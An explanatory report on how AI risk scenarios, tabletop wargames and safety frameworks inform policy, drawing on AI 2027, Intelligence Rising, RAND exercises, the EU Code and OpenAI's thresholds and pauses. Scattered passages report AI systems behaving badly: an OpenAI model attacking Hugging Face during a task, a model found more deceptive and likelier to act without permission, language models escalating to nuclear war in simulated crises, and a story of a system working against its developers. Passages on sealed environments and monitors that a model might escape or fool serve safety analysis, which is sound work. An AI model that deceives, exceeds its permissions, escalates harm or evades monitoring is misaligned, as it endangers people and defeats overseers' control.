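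The team members made the ratings themselves, rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and consider the ranking tentative. They also point out that giving every scenario equal weight can bias the ranking. Of 15 US government planning scenarios from the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, so a capability that helps only against terrorists would have scored well even if nobody thought terrorism was the most likely disaster.

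### One detailed story

*AI 2027* describes one future in great detail. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over more and more of the company's research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and the company's staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

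Writing month by month forces authors to decide who acts, what they know and how long each step takes. The label "fast, concentrated" in the regulator's grid leaves all of that open. But a single story, even one with two endings, is a poor test of a plan, because both endings share everything before the split. Britain had a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

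Each added detail also makes a story less probable. If a story has ten events, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A story with only the first three has a 51% chance. But a low probability for the whole story doesn't refute its broad claim. AI could automate AI research within a few years even if no company resembling OpenBrain ever exists and China steals nothing.

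Readers often find a more detailed scenario more likely, because details can supply causes that make an outcome easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first group's was 0.14%. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

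Merely imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they tended to expect the result they had imagined. Considering several futures doesn't always prevent this. Philip Tetlock asked specialists to think through different futures for countries such as Canada, and afterwards their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters.

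Other experiments are more favourable. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios, which helps because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that experts making long-range investment decisions became more or less supportive of an investment depending on how well it did in the scenario they had just used. After working with several scenarios, the experts leaned towards more flexible options.

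These results suggest using scenarios to find flexible plans but not to estimate probabilities. A planner who needs both could ask people for their probabilities before they read any stories, and check that the answers add up to 100%. None of these experiments tested whether scenario planning leads to better results years later. The Shell case is only weak evidence that it does, because we hear much less about companies that wrote scenarios and did badly.

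### How a tabletop exercise works

A planner working alone has to guess how everyone else will respond. In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies or other groups. The organisers describe a situation, the teams have limited time to decide what to do, and a referee works out the results and describes the new situation. Afterwards, everyone discusses why they acted as they did.

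Some exercises are very simple. *Can wargaming help*, in Crisis Response Journal, describes one in which players acted as policymakers and chose strict, moderate or minimal regulation for healthcare AI, such as tools that transcribe doctors' appointments. A full military wargame, by contrast, can last a week and take a year to prepare. The referee may follow fixed rules, roll dice, use personal judgement or combine all three.

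Intelligence Rising is an exercise about a race to build advanced AI. It usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represent the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams don't know each other's choices when they make their own, and they can keep some of them secret. The facilitator then works out all the results together, using dice and each team's scores for budget and for military, cyber and "soft" power. If a team builds AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, another roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

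Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, run between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Companies nearly always raced each other when research was public, and the teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing its AI. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate.

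### RAND's exercises

RAND's exercises aim more narrowly to find out what officials would need in a particular crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had helped fund, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

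Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated all three sessions, though their list has seven:

- when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis
- how to act against a company that the state has backed
- how to manage a model's risks without a reliable way to test it
- how to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to get lasting reforms
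- which countries to share intelligence with

The second, third and fourth issues follow from the script, so any group of officials would probably have discussed them. How the officials handled the crisis is more informative. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. A government can fix both problems in advance, even if no real crisis resembles FlowGPT.

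RAND has run other scenarios more often. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic. An earlier *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) covers four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended how the country should respond.

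### What repeated outcomes can show

All 43 games of Intelligence Rising used much the same rules, and some of those rules made the recurring outcomes more likely. The games are therefore weaker evidence of how an AI race would go than 43 independent experiments would be.

| Recurring outcome | Rule or design choice behind it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly to AI | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
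| Nationalising AI companies is easier in China | The American team has to pass extra checks to do it |
| American elections disrupt long-term plans | An election takes place every two turns |
| Teams compete for researchers, chips and data | These resources determine how fast a team's AI improves |

These rules may well be realistic, but the evidence for them is whatever persuaded the designers to adopt them, and playing the game again adds little to that evidence.

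The people involved also shared many assumptions. The three facilitators helped design the game, exchanged lessons between games and wrote the paper together. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they had to rely on memory for many of the others. The players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many came from groups already interested in AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this and would like other teams to design and run their own games.

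These limits matter most for the paper's findings about China. Players in the role of the Chinese government were usually at least as careful about AI safety as those playing the American government, and the facilitators say they grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race. But the in-person games were all held in Europe, the United States or Singapore, and the rest were online. The games are therefore better evidence of how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government than of how it would behave.

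A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much shared assumptions can matter. If the results of any two games have a correlation of ρ, then n games are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent games

If the correlation between games were 0.2, an illustrative figure, 43 games would give about as much information as 4.6 independent ones. Another 387 games with the same design would raise that only to 5.0. A few games by designers who disagreed with the first team would add much more. The original team could also change one rule at a time. For example, if it removed the extra checks on nationalisation and American companies still stayed private, those checks would no longer explain the outcome.

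Some results are more persuasive because the players' beliefs would have pushed them the other way. Many players worried about AI safety, but no team about to deploy the most advanced AI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. However, the game rewarded teams for winning, and players near the end of an afternoon may want to see what happens. The result therefore shows that competition can overcome good intentions in a game, but not how often it would in a real company.

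Agreement between exercises is also useful. Players in Intelligence Rising and officials in RAND's European sessions both found that negotiating with other countries took too long once a crisis had begun. The two exercises had different designers, participants and scripts, so the rules of one game probably don't fully explain the finding.

### AI as referee and player

Language models make it easy to repeat an exercise, but the choice of referee can change the results. The preprint *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this on 378 actions from nine games about an attack by AI agents on the website Hugging Face. The players' actions came from a fixed script. For each action, the referee set a target that a die roll had to reach. Epstein changed the referee but kept the original rolls.

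In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target at 12 by its own judgement and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Rerunning the same AI referee changed 14–16% of the outcomes when it judged freely and 3–6% when it could only adjust the rulebook's target. Replacing the rulebook with a panel of four AI systems reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out. The number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so an organiser who checked only the overall success rate would have noticed almost no difference. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and most of the AI referees changed how often that finding appeared. Epstein can't tell which referee was right, but an organiser could at least publish how many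 rulings each conclusion depends on.

Other researchers use language models as the players. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with more than 300 turns. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models chose from 27 actions during a simulated 14-day crisis. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated later.

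Payne's 21 games are useful evidence for anyone thinking of using a language model as a military adviser, but much weaker evidence about human leaders. In a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. Models also differ from one another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* cites another test in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Payne's games included only three models, and more games between the same three wouldn't show how other models behave.

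The language of the instructions might also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and examines whether cultural associations in other languages can make a model more restrained. If translating the instructions changes how often a model launches missiles, the original result depended partly on the language, which is unrelated to the crisis.

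## How governments and developers use scenarios and risk estimates

Scenarios and risk estimates matter more when a real decision depends on them than in a tabletop exercise, where players need not act on what they learn. Such decisions include whether a company may release a model, what a government should plan for over the next few years, and who takes charge when an AI system causes harm. The release decision has the most detailed rules, many of them from the European Union.

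### What the EU asks for before release

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies can meet those duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, but the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of obeying the law. Companies may also comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

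The table shows what a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to do before putting a model on the market.

| Step | Duty | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| Modelling | Model each risk with state-of-the-art methods, building on the scenarios | Which method |
| Estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers |
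| Acceptance | Set criteria, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Where the limit lies |

So the Code doesn't require numbers. A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros would satisfy the estimation duty, but so would calling the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high". Those words can describe very different risks. If "high" means €10 billion of damage, an "unlikely" event has an expected cost of €10 million when its probability is 0.1% and €1 billion when it is 10%.

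The estimate doesn't have to determine the release decision either. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For these, the company must define tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. It could therefore record that a catastrophe is unlikely and then base the decision almost entirely on capability tests. But it must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which is hard to do without some estimate of harm.

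The Code also requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company may give a range or a probability distribution, and may use surveys and joint forecasts, but it must state its assumptions. Its safety margin must also allow for possible errors, and the Code's examples include how accurate similar assessments have been. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in both hacking and biology, so a company that took that record seriously would leave a wide margin in those areas.

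The company then sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers had their own safety frameworks before the Code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023 and counts twelve such policies. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's two main thresholds. "High" capability is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability is enough to create unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

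In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company follows the EU Code. The company defines severe harm partly in numbers, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It says it estimates the probability and severity of most risks the framework covers. But it makes those estimates using tiers that describe model abilities in words, and it decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

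For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because, if each model were compared with the previous year's AI, a series of small improvements could add up to a lot of help for novices without any model crossing the threshold. But the tier doesn't account for how many novices would try, or how many people they would harm.

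Like Murray and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues object that such thresholds don't measure the risk itself. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if the developer can watch for misuse and block it. A limit on the probability of harm would reflect that difference. It would also let a regulator add up risks from several companies, which can't be done with ratings such as "High". If ten companies each release a model with an independent 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year.

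The case against risk thresholds is mostly practical. Touzet and colleagues themselves accept that numerical estimates aren't always feasible. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a capability test, but terrorists' willingness to use AI is much harder to check. When an estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, a model can be well under the limit or far over it depending on whose judgement the company uses.

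*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which developers use limits on risk to choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

In the earlier invented example, 200 attempts a year with a 5% success rate cause $10 million of damage without AI. If a regulator allows a model to add at most $5 million a year, and AI affects only the success rate, that rate can rise to 7.5%. Experts then identify a benchmark task that only a model capable of raising the rate above 7.5% could reliably do, and a model that can do it has crossed the threshold.

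The answer depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. If AI also raises the number of attempts to 360, the damage is $18 million even at the old success rate, which exceeds the limit whatever the AI model's benchmark score. Still, people could debate those assumptions months before a finished model is waiting for release, which seems a better use of today's rough risk models than a last-minute calculation.

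### Safety cases during training

Rules about release come too late if a model does harm while the company is still training it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

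Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

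The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed measures. Developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training has to stop. They would also keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

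A safety case can be persuasive without giving the probability of harm. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to cover every route to harm or estimate the likelihood of each, and argue that risk models should supply evidence for them. Suppose a case relies on a sealed computing environment and a monitor. Like the reactor's two backup pumps, they may fail together, because a model capable enough to escape the environment may also be good at fooling the monitor. The written argument could be almost identical whether or not the failures are linked, so a reviewer should ask for evidence on whether they are.

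### Official scenarios for 2030

Official bodies have described several possible futures for AI to inform broad policy, such as planning schools or taxes, where a government isn't deciding whether to approve a single AI model. The UK Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in 2023, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence backed by more than 30 countries, also considers how AI could develop by 2030.

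| | UK Government Office for Science | OECD | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Government foresight staff, with outside experts | OECD staff, using published evidence and expert advice | More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Futures | Five, which differ in AI's abilities, its safety, who controls it, how people use it, and world politics | Four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | Progress slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates |
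| Probabilities for these futures | None | None | None |
| Intended use | Background for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Helping governments prepare | Shared evidence for governments, without policy recommendations |

The British futures are better for testing a policy. A regulator might need different staff and powers in "AI Disappoints" than in "AI 'Wild West'", where many groups misuse AI. But the five futures cover only some of the possible combinations, so it would make no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

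The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves, and together they cover nearly every possible pace. A planner whose choice between plans depends on how likely each scenario is can therefore ask forecasters for probabilities that add up to 100%. But the scenarios leave out who controls AI, which could matter as much to a regulator as how capable it is.

Someone also has to keep comparing the scenarios with events. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code warned that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following the latest developments and working out what they meant for the office. They gave this warning in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

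### Preparing for incidents

In January 2026, Australia's National AI Centre published *Test your scenario*, a set of short workplace exercises. The web page for the exercises recommends them for organisations that use AI or plan to. The facilitator guide has three scenarios: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with false claims written by AI.

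Each exercise takes an hour and needs three to five people, none of whom has to be a technical expert. The facilitator spends ten minutes introducing the scenario, which the participants haven't seen before, and gives them ten minutes to discuss it. Over the next half hour the facilitator adds new developments, known as injects, to increase the pressure. The participants spend the last ten minutes agreeing on one to three actions that the organisation could make progress on within a few months.

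The guide's most useful advice may be to ask for specifics. When someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. A team that can't answer has found a real gap, however unlikely the scenario. The organisation could run a different scenario six months later to see whether it has closed the gap.

These exercises are far too small to prepare a country for a major attack, the kind of crisis RAND's European sessions dealt with. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. It used them to develop a guide to sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025. The guide is a concrete result, but it doesn't show that anyone would respond better in a real emergency.

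### Evidence that decisions changed

In May 2025, soon after the publication of *AI 2027*, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

This is good evidence that the scenario got a powerful person's attention, but not that it changed a policy or was accurate. *AI 2027* was less than two months old, so its forecasts had hardly been tested. The story could also support opposite policies, since one reader may conclude that both countries should slow down and another that America must stay ahead of China.

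The effect of the British scenarios is also hard to isolate. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented the government's published analysis of AI risks and announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech. But months earlier the government had set up the taskforce on advanced AI that became the institute, so the scenarios may have helped to explain a decision that ministers had largely made already.

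The clearest examples of changed decisions involve capability thresholds, tests and incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model on August 7, 2026, until the work met stricter security controls. Internal tests had suggested that the model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The threshold probably influenced the decision, because OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed it.

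The cause of the wider slowdown that month is less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the Astra results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for it. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Without the attack, the threshold might have led to a smaller response.

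In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation a normal decision about a product that wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI changed its plan because of test results, and its explanation doesn't rely on an estimated probability of catastrophe.

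### When the decision comes first

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low estimate of the model's risk. In the earlier misuse example, fairly small changes to three multipliers raised the estimated added damage from $6.7 million a year to $39.8 million. If the limit were $10 million a year, a company could pass by choosing the low value for each multiplier, and each choice might look reasonable by itself. A campaigner who wanted to stop the release could choose the high values. The writer of a scenario can slant it in a similar way by choosing which future to describe and where the story ends.

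Publishing the assumptions is one safeguard, because critics can then change them and see whether the conclusion holds. Under the EU Code, the AI Office normally gets the full report, but the public may see much less. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, describes OpenAI's process but doesn't give a probability of harm that a reader could recalculate.

Outside review can deal with secret evidence if reviewers are free to report what they find. Companies that follow the Code must give suitable independent evaluators free access to a released model, unless it counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The companies can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, where developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and a regulator compares the result with limits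 set beforehand.

That requires a regulator with the power to refuse. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, should evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards but not approve or block releases. In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. Mandatory testing would give the government information, but if the government couldn't block a release, the company that profits from the release would still make the final decision.

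The third safeguard is to agree in advance which results will trigger which actions. A company can weaken this by rewriting its framework when a model gets close to a threshold. OpenAI was planning changes to its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, just as Astra approached the Critical level. The changes could have made the framework stricter, but outsiders need to compare the old and new versions to judge that. The EU Code requires companies to record how and why they changed their frameworks.

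On November 30, OpenAI proposed triggers for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of ability. The first level would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had an interest in the proposal because it had paused training in September, and common rules would stop rivals from gaining on a company that paused. That is a reason to look closely at the details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

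The proposed measure of ability combines other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, and lower is better. But perplexity also depends on how a company cuts text into pieces, and companies do this differently. If two models both give a word a probability of 1 in 100, the one that treats the word as a single piece has a perplexity of 100 on it, while the one that cuts it in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10.

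InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies. The values also miss improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. An independent tester could make the values comparable by giving every model the same unpublished text and scoring each model per character. The tester would still need access to the models before release and a separate test for the gains from reasoning.
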